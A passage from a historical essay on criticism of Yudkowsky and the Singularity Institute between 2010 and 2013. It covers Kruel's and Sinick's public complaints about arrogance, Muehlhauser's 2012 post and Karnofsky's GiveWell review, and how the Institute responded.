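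Several commenters replied that they read LessWrong to relax, or to learn about biases and existential risk, and had never expected it to make them more effective. Friedman accepted that the site probably did such readers good, though he warned that many addictions begin with a legitimate use of painkillers. His argument applies only to people who mistake reading for training. He believed that most readers made this mistake, but his evidence was his own experience and a poll of his friends. He admitted that the case was thin and said he would rather start a practice group than spend time perfecting the argument.

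Members didn't punish Friedman for saying this. An earlier comment of his, that people on the site preferred debating biases to the dull work of correcting them, had quickly become the top comment under an essay by Salamon. He wrote that he was consistently well received when he pointed out the community's errors. He also wondered whether Yudkowsky and the Institute had avoided organised training because they hated anything that seemed cultish. If so, the fear of looking like a cult may have lost them some of the practical people they needed.

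### Manner and content

Imagining someone following a custom politely helps separate the effect of its content from the effect of its manner. Friedman would have had the same complaint about a more courteous LessWrong. Politeness would not have answered Hibbard's doubts about politics or made cryonics appealing to people who found it morbid, so these objections were to content. Samantha could have defended rule by experts without sneering at the public, but anyone committed to democracy would still have disagreed with her.

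In Loosemore's case, the problem was mainly Yudkowsky's manner. If Yudkowsky had sent him the same reading list without calling him ignorant, Loosemore might have left unconvinced but not as an enemy. The word "lousy" likewise added nothing to the case for cryonics. Karma votes are harder to classify. Most people can accept that strangers disagree with them, but a score comes with no reasons they can answer.

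Deleting Roko's post would have put people off even if Yudkowsky had handled it gently. A private, friendly message might have kept Roko on the site, but readers would still have wondered why an institute devoted to clear thinking was hiding an idea. Members had justified their bluntness by saying that it let anyone point out a mistake, and Yudkowsky had now stopped them from discussing a possible mistake of his own.

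## The public complaints of arrogance in 2010

Within weeks of the deletion, LessWrong members were arguing in public about whether Yudkowsky thought too highly of himself. Alexander Kruel, who had given money to the Singularity Institute, began the argument in August 2010 by asking why he should believe the institute at all.

### Kruel's question

In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, Kruel wrote that he could follow much of the reasoning on the site but could not judge how far to trust it. The Institute seemed to him to base estimates on other estimates, and he wanted to know what data supported them. He called the result a "castle in the air". There was no peer review and no outsider had examined the case, yet people were donating considerable sums. As an example, he said the many-worlds interpretation might be the best reading of quantum mechanics, but he doubted that anyone should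 base further speculation on it without more evidence.

Kruel also wondered why other well-informed people were so calm. Hanson, Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity, were not using all their influence to warn the world. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had not signalled support. Educated people outside the site told Kruel there were too many open questions to put this danger ahead of others. "What do you expect me to do, just believe Eliezer Yudkowsky?" he asked. He had already believed many things that made sense but turned out to be wrong.

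Yudkowsky was preparing for that year's Singularity Summit, but he answered point by point and asked other members to find the links. He told Kruel to factor his doubts into an expected-utility calculation and give to whichever charity then did the most good per dollar. He said that scientists would not review such long arguments because they would gain no prestige from it, and that few other thinkers had raised the alarm because good reasoning is rare and one mistake can ruin it. He also wrote that Kruel probably hadn't "done enough reading in key places" to judge, and that with more reading Kruel might come to sense that the reasoning was better than anything he had seen before.

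Yudkowsky had some reason to think that Kruel hadn't done the reading. Kruel later revised his post, but *Other Existential Risks* (2010) quotes the phrase "exponential evolving superhuman AI" from the original. The Institute expected an AI to improve faster than exponentially, by a process that had nothing to do with evolution. But Kruel had asked how an outsider could tell whether to trust the Institute. Yudkowsky answered that Kruel would be able to tell after he had read enough, which doesn't help someone decide whether to start reading.

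Other members complained that Yudkowsky had singled out Kruel's weaker points. Yudkowsky replied that he first had to know whether Kruel had read the essays on quantum mechanics. He said that if Kruel had read them and still could not see that many-worlds was obviously true, his real question was what someone not intelligent enough to follow the arguments should believe. One member asked whether Yudkowsky thought Hanson was stupid too, since Hanson hadn't been convinced either. Another brought up Norvig, who had far better credentials and reportedly thought AGI would not be worth attempting for another couple of decades.

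When they pressed him further, Yudkowsky gave some versions of his case that took only a few sentences. For example, he wrote that most possible artificial minds would be unfriendly, and that most of the methods people think of for building a friendly one would fail because people's intuitions are flawed. He explained that the long arguments were mainly there to answer objections. A reader found this "quite helpful" and realised that they had wanted an executive summary.

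Others also gave Kruel useful answers. One donor, who had personally paid more than 3% of the Institute's running costs that year, told him that the Institute would very likely fail and that he supported it because he could find nobody better. Another member compared chess ratings to show that machines could already surpass people at something difficult. Grandmasters start at about 2500, Garry Kasparov peaked at 2851, and the program Rybka was rated 3265. Kruel said this was much closer to the kind of evidence he wanted than the earlier comments were, but he did not think a machine's skill at chess showed that it could threaten humanity.

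### How a boast could harm the cause

Kruel's post prompted Jonah Sinick, who posted as multifoliaterose, to make his own complaint public. Sinick was the mathematics graduate student whose acquaintances did not find Yudkowsky credible. He had raised the complaint in a comment in July and then, at another member's suggestion, privately with the Institute. He published *Existential Risk and Public Relations* during the Summit.

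Sinick explained the damage with a comparison he took from Yvain, a popular writer on LessWrong. Yvain had suggested that people's brains keep something like a karma score for everything they come across, and that people avoid things with low scores. According to Sinick, a listener who hears a claim he can't believe, even a true one, marks down the speaker's other claims. If he knows that the speaker campaigns about existential risk, he marks down that subject too, especially if the claim sounded like a bid for status. Other people, who may never have heard the claim, then avoid the subject so that they won't be associated with it.

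Sinick cited a video in which Yudkowsky described what would happen if he "got hit by a meteorite". He said Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Marcello Herreshoff, a colleague, would be responsible for recognising another Yudkowsky if one turned up, but Yudkowsky didn't yet know of anyone else who could take over the project. Any small organisation should know who would replace its key people, and Yudkowsky was probably just being frank. But Sinick worried that people would take Yudkowsky to mean that his work mattered more than almost anyone else's, a claim they had no way to check.

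This particular remark can't have put off many people. A commenter pointed out that the video had only about 500 views, most of them probably from sympathetic LessWrong readers. Sinick agreed and said he had chosen the remark as a clear example of a kind that had spread more widely in milder forms.

Some LessWrong members discounted people's opinions in the same way. In the discussion under Sinick's post, someone asked how good Yudkowsky's arguments could be if they had not convinced Goertzel. A member replied that Goertzel believed in psychic phenomena, so his opinion counted for little. The member argued that someone who can't reach a sane conclusion about one subject is less likely to reach one about another. A critic objected that this argument could be used against any contrarian, including Hanson, who wanted to halve spending on health care. The inference is reasonable in moderation,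 but members who used it against Goertzel could hardly call it irrational when a mathematician used it against Yudkowsky.

It is harder to justify thinking less of the cause because of the speaker. Someone who stops trusting Yudkowsky should ignore his claims and return to whatever they thought about AI before they heard of him. Sinick believed that people ended up less interested than they had been before. This is plausible, because a subject that previously had no reputation with them now had a bad one. A young scientist who will soon need a job also has good reason to fear being associated with it.

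Sinick concluded that donations to the Institute were probably increasing existential risk. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow there, believed that the Institute did more good than harm to the cause's reputation. Sinick thought that even if Shulman was right, donors would do better to withhold their money and tell the Institute they would give it only if the staff were required to take great care not to make claims that people found incredible. Since the Institute ran on a few hundred thousand dollars a year, a handful of large donors could have put real pressure on it.

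### Newcomers and regulars respond

The sympathetic newcomer who had seen "red flags" said Sinick had, if anything, understated the problem. He did not endorse every complaint and thought many of the offending statements might be true, but he said they needed more careful wording. He argued that a closed circle could talk however it liked, but a community trying to spread its ideas through a large public website had to consider how they would sound to strangers.

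Another member had spent the past week wondering whether to leave. This member enjoyed the quality of the discussions and shared the site's taste for game theory, but had no real interest in AI, existential risk or cryonics. That boredom was part of the problem, so more modesty from Yudkowsky might not have persuaded the member to stay. Baez replied with an invitation to his new blog, Azimuth.

The reader who had become interested in AI through Yudkowsky's essays was puzzled by the complaint, and asked whether he had an unusual personality that made him willing to listen to strange claims. Sinick guessed that he did, and said he was the same. Someone else suggested that people who discover the ideas alone feel clever, while those who hear about them from a friend may feel that the friend is showing them up. On this view, intelligent people who think they have most things worked out may resent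 that most.

One newcomer admitted that much of the material made their "kook bells go off", but asked why that mattered. They argued that a small group of scientists would have to solve the problem, so public opinion might be irrelevant. They added that someone who thinks an organisation is nuts is no worse for fundraising than someone who has never heard of it, and that an organisation that divides opinion sharply may even raise more. Another commenter answered that the Institute needed a good name with government funders, investors, and bright young people choosing a career. The newcomer was right that scoffers don't reduce donations, but a professor who scoffs can put off a whole class of students.

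One commenter, unconvinced by the Institute, thought its problems went beyond presentation. People who study epidemics have to satisfy reviewers and win grants, so their public statements improve "by necessity". The Institute got most of its money from private donors, who did not subject it to similar scrutiny.

### The case for candour

Some members thought that Sinick's advice would make things worse. One had watched Yudkowsky's debates on the video site Bloggingheads, and at first worried whenever an awkward question came up that Yudkowsky would back away from his views. Instead Yudkowsky answered directly and sounded quite reasonable. The viewer came to look forward to these questions, and said he would have stopped listening if Yudkowsky had waffled. Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor, argued that people can't choose how confident they are, and that appearing less confident than they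 are is the same as lying.

Sinick replied to Nesov that people can choose the order in which they say things. A speaker who gives the reasons first and then the conclusion sounds less certain without hiding anything. Yudkowsky could have explained why he thought AI was dangerous and how few people worked on it, and let listeners decide how important that made him.

A commenter objected that an organisation that asks for donations will sooner or later have to say whether it thinks its work is worth more than everybody else's. Sinick answered that it was normal to give some information only when people asked for it. An honest answer would still sound immodest, but someone who had asked would at least be prepared for it, whereas the people who watched the video hadn't asked Yudkowsky how much the world depended on him.

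### Would anyone have missed them?

According to Sinick, Vassar thought that people who turned away from existential risk because of remarks like Yudkowsky's were too irrational to be worth recruiting. Sinick said he might have misunderstood and asked Vassar to clarify his position publicly. One commenter found the position reasonable. Another pointed out that wealthy people are often not very rational, and that an extra hundred million dollars for existential risk would help even if they spent much of it on the less likely dangers.

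Another contributor preferred a few excellent allies to a crowd who would think "oh, cool" and do nothing, and so cared mainly about the top 5% of the audience. They conceded that the audience's size still mattered, since a larger audience has more people in its top 5%.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people read about the Institute and that 50 of them could do useful research. A boastful remark drives away 600 readers, leaving the 400 who can tolerate strange claims. This argument then depends on how many of the 50 are among those 400, and so on how closely tolerance goes with research ability.

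| Link between tolerance and ability (invented figures) | Able readers who stay | Able readers who leave | Able share of those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 5% |
| Weak | 25 | 25 | 6.25% |
| Strong | 45 | 5 | 11.25% |

If the link is strong, Vassar is nearly right, because the Institute loses only five able people and the remaining audience is more than twice as promising. If the link is weak, the Institute loses half of its able readers and the audience is hardly any better. The Institute also saves very little by losing the other readers, since lukewarm readers of a website take up almost no one's time.

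Candour might make up for some of the loss by inspiring the people who stay. Suppose that one in ten of the 50 able readers, or five people, would have joined the Institute if nobody had boasted. If the link is strong, 45 readers remain, and the Institute still gets five recruits if one in nine of them joins. If the link is weak, only 25 remain, and one in five would have to join, so the remark would have to double the rate at which they join.

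Sinick thought intelligence and openness to strange ideas were only weakly linked. Most of the equally intelligent people he had met were far less open than he was, and he did not think this ruled them out as researchers. Another member expected the two traits to go together. Neither offered evidence beyond personal experience. Sinick's view seems more likely to be right about boasts in particular. A mathematician may accept a bizarre theorem because he can check the proof, but still distrust a man who suggests that the planet's safety depends on him.

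### "Delusions of grandeur"

On 17 August, in *Other Existential Risks*, Sinick turned to the Institute's claim that AI was the best thing for it to work on. Two days later, *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010) made the argument much more personal. Sinick reported that most people he knew outside LessWrong who had heard of Yudkowsky thought he suffered from "extreme delusions of grandeur". LessWrong reminded them of Objectivism, the movement around the novelist Ayn Rand, whose followers also called her philosophy rational. Sinick's own view was milder, though he too saw "unsettling parallels". He admitted that in high school he himself had believed that God had planned for him to save the human race. He also called Yudkowsky "deeply humane and compassionate" and said that Yudkowsky had seemed like a long-lost brother to him.

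Part of Sinick's evidence was that Yudkowsky had not denied the charge. A reader, JRMayne, had written that Yudkowsky seemed to consider himself the most important person in human history. Yudkowsky replied without disputing this, and did not respond when Sinick invited him to. This was weak evidence, because he and his colleagues were busy with the Summit and a workshop that followed it. Sinick became less sure of the charge after a reader pointed him to an essay in which Yudkowsky had expressed doubts about his own abilities.

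JRMayne had also said that he would not donate even if Yudkowsky stopped making such remarks, because Yudkowsky would apparently still be thinking them. Sinick's plan for more careful public statements could not address this objection. The objection had some merit, because donors would be better off knowing if the Institute's chief researcher had badly misjudged his own importance.

The most careful reply came from a member who broke the charge into separate claims. The member argued that if the world is in danger, and Friendly AI is possible and would help, then anyone who contributes to it even slightly is doing something more important than most people are, and is right to think so. A critic who rejects that conclusion has to dispute either the claim that the person's work contributes or one of the claims about the world. The member still thought Yudkowsky overestimated his technical ability,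 though less than Sinick suggested. Sinick agreed with nearly all of this, but added that anyone working on Friendly AI also depends on farmers, plumbers and teachers.

Yudkowsky asked whether Sinick's argument implied that nobody was ever allowed to believe they were saving the world. He was also amused by the idea that overestimating his own importance would be terrible because he might then destroy the world.

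Sinick had complained of Yudkowsky's overconfidence, but he then made a very overconfident claim himself, that the chance of Yudkowsky playing a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project was less than one in a billion. Another commenter made a rough estimate of at least one in 10,000 and showed why Sinick's figure was hard to defend. Someone who is 90% sure that Sinick's method is right, and gives the remaining 10% to the method that yields one in 10,000, should put the overall chance at 0.9 × 0.000000001 plus 0.1 × 0.0001, or about one in 100,000. So even a 10% doubt about his method should have made Sinick's answer about 10,000 times larger.

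Other critics saw no point in diagnosing someone they had never met. One worried less about Yudkowsky's self-confidence than about the Institute's "insularity", since scientists had not tested its ideas in the usual way. Members replied that LessWrong was a joint project with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, whose director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had invited Yudkowsky to write two chapters of a book on global catastrophes. An academic could weigh Bostrom's endorsement without reading the Sequences.

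In a fourth post, on 21 August, Sinick complained that the Institute was not open enough about its work. Yvain defended the Institute but first conceded that, compared with charities in general, "SIAI is a sucky charity, and they know it". Better charities, he said, could count the cases of tuberculosis they prevented and did not employ people who sounded like "megalomaniacal mad scientists". He trusted the Institute somewhat more than this comparison suggested because the Sequences and years of dealing with its staff had given him additional evidence. Newcomers did not have that evidence, so by Yvain's reasoning they would have been right to stay away.

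### Sinick changes his mind

On 1 October 2010, Sinick published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, a list of eight mistakes he had made in August. He had started posting while the staff were too busy to reply, which some readers saw as an ambush. He had let his feelings drive the last two posts and had made personal criticisms before trying other approaches. He had also stated his low opinion of Yudkowsky's chances without first explaining it. Because he had praised so little, readers suspected he had an agenda against the Institute.

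The episode supports Sinick's original argument. He made one claim that his readers found absurd, and some of them stopped taking the rest seriously.

After long conversations with Shulman, he also learned that the Institute was doing useful work he hadn't known about, and that some of its policies were better than they had looked. He wished he had shown his drafts to someone there. But he did not withdraw his claim that Yudkowsky's remarks put people off, and he still thought that donors should be sceptical of any charity until it gave them good evidence of its results. The complaint about arrogance persisted after his apology, and Muehlhauser took it up in a 2012 post.

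In February 2014, Sinick added notes to his old posts saying that the organisation, by then called MIRI, had changed so much that his criticisms no longer applied. He wrote that he would have framed *The Importance of Self-Doubt* differently, because it had negative connotations he had tried to avoid. He did not say that his acquaintances in 2010 had misjudged what they saw.

In 2010 he had warned that one person's poor reputation could spread to a cause. By 2015 he had finished his doctorate, worked at GiveWell and become a defender of the community. He told a newcomer who had formed much the same bad impression that a lot of it was "a cultural clash". Communities have different blind spots and ways of talking, he said, so a newcomer can mistake people for lunatics when they are no less rational than people in the newcomer's own community. He had come from academia and had made this mistake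 himself. To counter the bad impression, he also mentioned that Bill Gates had recently expressed serious concern about AI, and he listed his own qualifications and those of other members whom the newcomer might find credible.

A clash of cultures would explain how sensible people on both sides could think so badly of each other. But the Institute was looking for recruits, so it had more to lose from the misunderstanding. The newcomer was not entirely satisfied with this explanation, and asked why Slate Star Codex, the blog of Scott Alexander, who had been known on LessWrong as Yvain, did not give the same impression.

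In the same discussion, Sinick said that academic mathematics was "actually functioning as a cult". A reader warned him that the word had immediately set off a "crank" alarm. Sinick thanked the reader and said people had been telling him to frame things more carefully.

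## How the Singularity Institute answered its critics, 2012 to 2013

In January 2012 the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, took up the complaint that Sinick had made in 2010. A LessWrong member had asked him whether outsiders might think less of an organisation run by a recent intern, and Muehlhauser had answered "Not really". He soon learned that something he had written had lowered some readers' opinion of him.

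Muehlhauser's essay *Leveling Up in Rationality* used examples from his own life to show what better reasoning could achieve. Some readers took it to mean that he was wonderful and that they should wish to be like him. In *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* (2012), he called this his own failure and part of a larger pattern. He wrote that the Institute seemed too arrogant, and perhaps was. He asked LessWrong readers for the worst examples, for the subjects on which the Institute was too arrogant or not arrogant enough, and for remedies. The post drew more than 300 comments.

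He also quoted a friend, who said that Caltech undergraduates and academic mathematicians have a taboo against boasting. They expect people to show their ability through their achievements, so even a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, must appear not to care about being clever. The friend thought that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had missed this because neither had formal technical training. Yudkowsky's claim to world-class mathematical ability, without technical publications to support it, had suggested to the friend that he didn't know much mathematics. This was one reason the friend didn't donate until meeting someone from the Institute in person. Muehlhauser had also boasted that everyone in the Institute's discussions knew "an insane amount" of all the major sciences, and the friend said that any Caltech undergraduate would roll their eyes at this.

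The friend is only one anonymous donor, but few other accounts link a boast so directly to money the Institute did not receive. A single meeting apparently repaired much of the damage.

### Modesty among physicists

Shmi, a LessWrong member who had been to graduate school in physics, confirmed that physicists treat a lack of modesty, real or false, as the mark of a crank. Stephen Hawking did not say "Hawking radiation" and Richard Feynman did not say "Feynman diagrams", at least in public. Physicists also expect a paper to open with a thorough review of other people's work.

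A particle physicist suggested two reasons for the custom. Anyone who survives the first-year mathematics courses is already well above average, so boasting about school achievements no longer impresses anyone. A physics department also contains only the top end of the bell curve, where the number of people drops quickly as ability rises, so most members are near the bottom of their own group and don't want to be reminded of it. For example, if a department took everyone with an IQ of at least 130 and nobody else, half of its members would score below about 134.

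The same physicist had just come from a meeting about an undergraduate's slides. The student had put "Dr" before her supervisors' names, and one of them told her that particle physicists don't list titles when they talk to each other. Everyone knows that "Leon" is Leon Lederman, who won a Nobel Prize, whereas "any idiot can be a doctor". Another member had been following this rule without consciously noticing it. People who pick up a custom like this may not think of it as a custom, so they take a stranger who breaks it for a fool.

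This makes the physicists' test less reliable for outsiders. Someone who boasts within a department has ignored years of hints, which may well reflect poor judgement, but Yudkowsky had never received those hints. Sinick, who came from academic mathematics, wrote in the same discussion that the modesty norm was unusually strong in that field, and that his 2010 criticism had been mistaken to that extent.

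The physicist also wondered whether academics were the right audience, since propaganda should reach the masses. But the Institute wanted to hire elite mathematicians, who were the most likely to think less of it for boasting.

### Publish something

Most of the advice to Muehlhauser was to achieve something first. One member's main suggestion, "by a big margin", was to produce new results in formal mathematics. Another argued that thousands of ordinary people had published scientific papers, so a group with special powers of reasoning should be able to do it in five minutes. This member added that refusing to publish made them "look like wimps", even if much of the ritual was a waste of time.

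Muehlhauser agreed that technical papers by Yudkowsky would make the Institute more credible, but he was not confident that writing them was the best way for Yudkowsky to reduce existential risk. A member called Bugmaster told him that, to outsiders, this sounded like a claim that Yudkowsky was always right and so had no need to seek approval from "the unwashed academic masses". Muehlhauser had meant only that there were many other useful things to do. But in his reply he treated publication as a kind of advertising, while Bugmaster's point was that academics also see it as a test, because an author can't be sure an idea is right until other experts have tried to find flaws in it.

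Kruel compared Yudkowsky with Greg Egan, the novelist whose pronouns Yudkowsky had borrowed. Egan had written a paper on quantum gravity with John Baez, and Baez told Kruel that Egan had worked out its key approximation. Kruel thought academics should be saying similar things about Yudkowsky, if they were true.

One sceptic complained that the Institute had boasted for years of advances in difficult mathematics that it never published, and that its answers to famous philosophical questions did not impress specialists. Muehlhauser replied that most of the 30 to 40 unwritten papers he had talked about concerned strategy, not decision theory (the study of how to choose between actions), but he otherwise "almost entirely" agreed.

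One commenter doubted that the people who asked for papers would behave any differently if they got them. A long-standing donor answered that the lack of publications was one of the main reasons he sometimes wondered whether to keep giving.

### Stop claiming special powers

An anonymous comment about rationality opened the discussion and was one of the most popular. The commenter found Muehlhauser's articles "self-congratulatory and, well, lame", and wrote that the staff supposedly knew huge amounts of science and constantly improved their beliefs, yet could not get one volunteer in 200 to spread some links.

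Muehlhauser admitted that there were many things the Institute was not yet good at, but said it had recently got better at working with volunteers. He also defended its talent. He described *Creating Friendly AI* as far ahead of its time, said that "Google's AGI team" and others were slowly coming to accept what Yudkowsky had worked out in the early 2000s, and praised the Sequences and the Harry Potter story. He thought a two-hour conversation with Carl Shulman would settle many people's doubts.

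The critic described how this list might look to a stranger. Yudkowsky had written something eleven years earlier that he now considered obsolete and that no field had adopted. He had also written "esoteric blog posts that some people like" and a new version of Harry Potter, which had no obvious connection to saving the world. Another member said the story did help, because people his age who had enjoyed it would listen to what he told them about Yudkowsky. The critic answered that it helped only with people who had read it, while papers in a mainstream journal impress even people who never read them.

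Readers who believed that the Sequences had improved their lives cited their own experience as evidence. One reported being "at least twice as happy" as in earlier years, but had no measurements from before. Another member replied that followers of New Age practices and Scientology also say their methods work. A third wrote that unless someone kept records, the community had only "smart people who post nice anecdotes". The Institute had created this difficulty by claiming to reason better than others, which invited people to examine its results. If it had claimed only to have noticed a danger, it could have asked them to examine its argument.

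### Leave the boasting to Yudkowsky

A member called Solvent thought Yudkowsky should say the things that were accurate but sounded arrogant, because "everyone already knows he's like that", while Muehlhauser stayed humble. Other people could write such remarks for Yudkowsky to publish under his name. Someone objected that this would make the Institute hard to tell apart from Scientology or a political party, and that supporters would stop trusting Yudkowsky when they found out. Solvent mostly gave up the ghost-writing idea.

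Solvent also thought that Yudkowsky had earned much of his confidence by settling most of the big questions in philosophy himself or brilliantly summarising other people's answers. Another member found arrogance refreshing, and one told Yudkowsky that he could not do his job without it. A third would not have been noticeably more likely to donate if the Institute had been half as arrogant, because he estimated the value of its work as negligible.

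Yudkowsky challenged readers to find where he had called himself a mathematical genius. Several people could not remember him claiming world-class ability, and one thought he had always been open about wishing he were better at mathematics. A newcomer pointed to an essay in which Yudkowsky had seemed to place himself on the fringes of genius, but conceded that he never said so outright. Other members tracked down a boast about learning mathematics very young. The friend who held back a donation may therefore have been reacting to a general impression rather than a specific claim that Yudkowsky could retract.

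Yudkowsky suspected that much of the supposed arrogance was invented by people who feel alarmed when someone attempts more than his social status allows, and who then look for evidence. He said he would take another explanation seriously only if it also showed why the same people couldn't stand his version of Harry Potter. This test favours his theory less than he thought, because he wrote both the essays and Harry's dialogue, and readers who disliked his manner would dislike it in both.

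One member accepted part of his theory and drew practical advice from it. The member argued that the danger was so large that nobody had enough status to declare themselves the right people to deal with it, but that anyone who wants other people's money has to do "a little dance" to earn it, however silly the dance. On this view, the Institute's refusal to dance was arrogant only if it still expected the money.

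Kruel answered Yudkowsky with quotations. In one, Yudkowsky wondered why he was even at a mainstream AI conference, since the researchers there were so far below the leading names. Muehlhauser said he could "smell the 'arrogance'", but asked whether any of the claims were false. Kruel disputed some of them and added that they were plainly false as public relations. He also said he had talked to many people who had left LessWrong and now spoke badly of it, and that their number was growing. Someone replied that any policy will drive some people away, and that he had fled websites whose moderators let anyone say anything.

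Muehlhauser's question was reasonable, but it would not help him with the mathematicians, who could not check whether Yudkowsky was better than most AI researchers and so judged him by how he talked. Muehlhauser also thought he had heard someone claim that the Institute was the best charity to give to, but could not find where. A member pointed him to Yudkowsky's statement. "Yup, there it is!" Muehlhauser replied, adding that Yudkowsky tended to be more forceful about this than he was himself.

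### Karnofsky declines

Karnofsky of GiveWell mattered more to the Institute than most of these commenters, because donors followed his advice. He came to the Summit in 2010 as an interested outsider, and in 2011 he interviewed the Institute's staff and debated the subject at length with Jaan Tallinn, one of its supporters. He had also read the vast majority of the Sequences. The argument had always seemed to him to skip important steps, but for a long time he thought he might not understand it well enough, and some supporters told him so. After many more conversations with supporters and informed non-supporters, he decided that his objections were sound and that the Institute had published no clear answer to them.

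In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. His technical objections were that even a carefully designed "Friendly" AI would probably be disastrous, that the Institute had neglected the safer option of software that only gives advice, and that its picture of the future was too specific to be likely. Kruel and Sinick were among those who commented on his draft.

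He also thought that claims as important as the Institute's should have attracted better endorsements if its staff had argued for them well. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he knew of no public statement by either man endorsing the Institute's specific views. He had watched both speak at Singularity Summits and had the impression that they disagreed with the Institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from openness and strong institutions.

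The Institute also had not set itself tests that it could fail. Karnofsky thought that charities often do badly because they get no sign when they are going wrong, whereas a company that makes something useless soon runs out of customers. He suggested a commercial product, as he had in 2011. The Institute's new strategic plan and monthly reports were an improvement, but they contained goals such as "publish more papers", with no number or deadline.

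Karnofsky's most damaging criticism concerned rationality. The staff and their supporters seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people, and he knew of no compelling evidence that they did. He had greatly enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, but he argued that someone can write sensible, entertaining essays about what makes a good basketball player without being good at basketball. He would have been more impressed by successful businesses, prestigious awards, or wealth and power. In support, he quoted Yudkowsky's warning to readers to be careful whenever they defined the rationalist as anyone but the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility".

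This standard is somewhat crude, since inherited money and luck also make people rich, and a good reasoner may not want power. But Karnofsky said he was open to other evidence. He also argued that the belief did harm even if it offended nobody, because people who think they reason better than their critics will blame disagreement on the critics' failings and so have less reason to improve their own arguments. They will also tend to hire and listen to people who already agree with them. He thought he saw several such problems at the Institute.

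Finally, Karnofsky said that a thief had taken $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, equivalent to 22% of its $541,080 budget that year. He saw the theft as a major failure of hiring, financial controls or both.

Karnofsky was not put off by the community's bluntness, as other people were. He admired the staff's sincere wish to help the world and the value they placed on being right over being conventional or polite. He even called the Institute an ideal subject for GiveWell's first public discussion of a charity's people, because its staff would rather hear the whole truth than have him spare their feelings. This made it easier for him to tell them why he was staying away.

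He also judged the cause separately from the organisation. He considered the reduction of existential risk a promising area for donors, and GiveWell planned to investigate it further. But he rejected the arguments that people should support the Institute because nobody else was working on the problem, or because even a tiny chance of success was enough. He suggested that donors who cared about the cause could put their money into a fund and wait for a better group. He believed that withholding money would probably help the Institute's mission more than donating would.

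Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words in reply, provided the Institute officially approved them. That was about a twentieth the length of the Sequences, so the staff would have to decide which of their arguments mattered.

### What Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky accepted

Muehlhauser read the draft before Karnofsky published it and told him that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, and that the rest were incorrect but the Institute had never answered them clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this strongly in the Institute's favour. In the comments, Muehlhauser then listed what had changed since September 2011, when the Institute hired him as a researcher and Louie Helm as its director of development.

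| Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|
| Very few peer-reviewed publications | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |
| No strategic plan | A plan that the board had approved |
| Little direct management of staff | Regular meetings between Muehlhauser and each employee |
| The Sequences or an academic chapter as the way to learn the basics | A plainer introduction, *Facing the Singularity* |
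| So little monitoring that the theft went unnoticed at first | Three or four people regularly checking the accounts |
| No write-up of Yudkowsky's decision theory in mainstream form | A contract with the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write one for a leading journal |

Muehlhauser described this modestly, writing that the Institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". It had also won court judgments to recover much of the stolen money, though he dated the theft to 2010.

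Yudkowsky added that the Institute could not have made any of these improvements with the funding it had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He said that a list of research problems had taken him 16 hours to write, that a donor database or a strategic plan cost very little, and that many of the changes came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he phoned the Institute's official advisers, most were pleased to hear from him and said nobody there had ever asked for their advice before.

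Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, concluded that it had lacked "general rationality" more than money. This went further than Karnofsky, who had said only that he saw no evidence of superior rationality there. Muehlhauser said that for eleven years the Institute had not been rational enough to read a beginner's guide. He also wrote that when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, he was not the only one there who felt uncomfortable asking people to donate. Some outsiders who had decided not to donate had therefore reached the same judgement as people working at the Institute.

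Yudkowsky then explained that he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of funds. He had known he could not run the organisation himself, and the people he had hoped would run it while he did research and wrote the Sequences had not managed it either. A commenter who had watched the Wikimedia Foundation and other charities grow thought this was normal, because small groups of enthusiasts often take years to become professional organisations, and afterwards everyone feels stupid for having taken so long. This is a fair defence of the Institute as a charity, but a weaker defence of it as a group that taught other people how to think.

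Neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser accepted Karnofsky's verdict. In June 2012, Yudkowsky wrote a separate post answering the objection about software that only gives advice. In July, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser argued that the Institute was still an important place for donors to give if they wanted to do the most good. He called Karnofsky intelligent and "capable of changing his mind about Big Things". In 2010 Yudkowsky had told Kruel that he probably hadn't read enough to judge. Muehlhauser didn't say this to Karnofsky, and it would have been hard for anyone to do so.

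### Courtesy and a new name

Muehlhauser had already tried a friendlier approach to Goertzel. The Institute had once paid for some of Goertzel's research, but he had publicly rejected its "Scary Idea" in 2010. In January 2012, the month of the post about arrogance, the two began a written dialogue. Muehlhauser thanked Goertzel for taking part and started with what they agreed on. Both thought that involuntary death was bad and could be prevented with the right technology, that people could improve themselves by merging with machines, and that humanity was on a risky course.

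They still disagreed about how likely an AI without a proven design was to destroy humanity. Rudeness had not been Goertzel's main complaint, and politeness gave him no new reason to believe the premises he had rejected in 2010. It did make the disagreement easier to follow, because readers could see that both people shared unusual hopes for the future and differed over a probability.

The Institute also moved its teaching of practical rationality to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Shmi had suggested in the arrogance discussion that it should keep this teaching apart from its ideas about the Singularity and Friendly AI, and Muehlhauser answered that this was already going "full steam ahead". The move partly met Karnofsky's complaint that the staff spent most of their time on things other than AI. It also let people take the warning about AI seriously without having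 to decide whether those who gave it were unusually rational.

By the time the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, it had also sold the Summit. The new name sounded like a research laboratory and dropped the word "Singularity", which most people associated with Kurzweil and some with religion. The change could make it less embarrassing for a professor to mention the organisation to colleagues, but it didn't provide the publications or endorsements that Karnofsky had asked for.

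### Karnofsky in 2016

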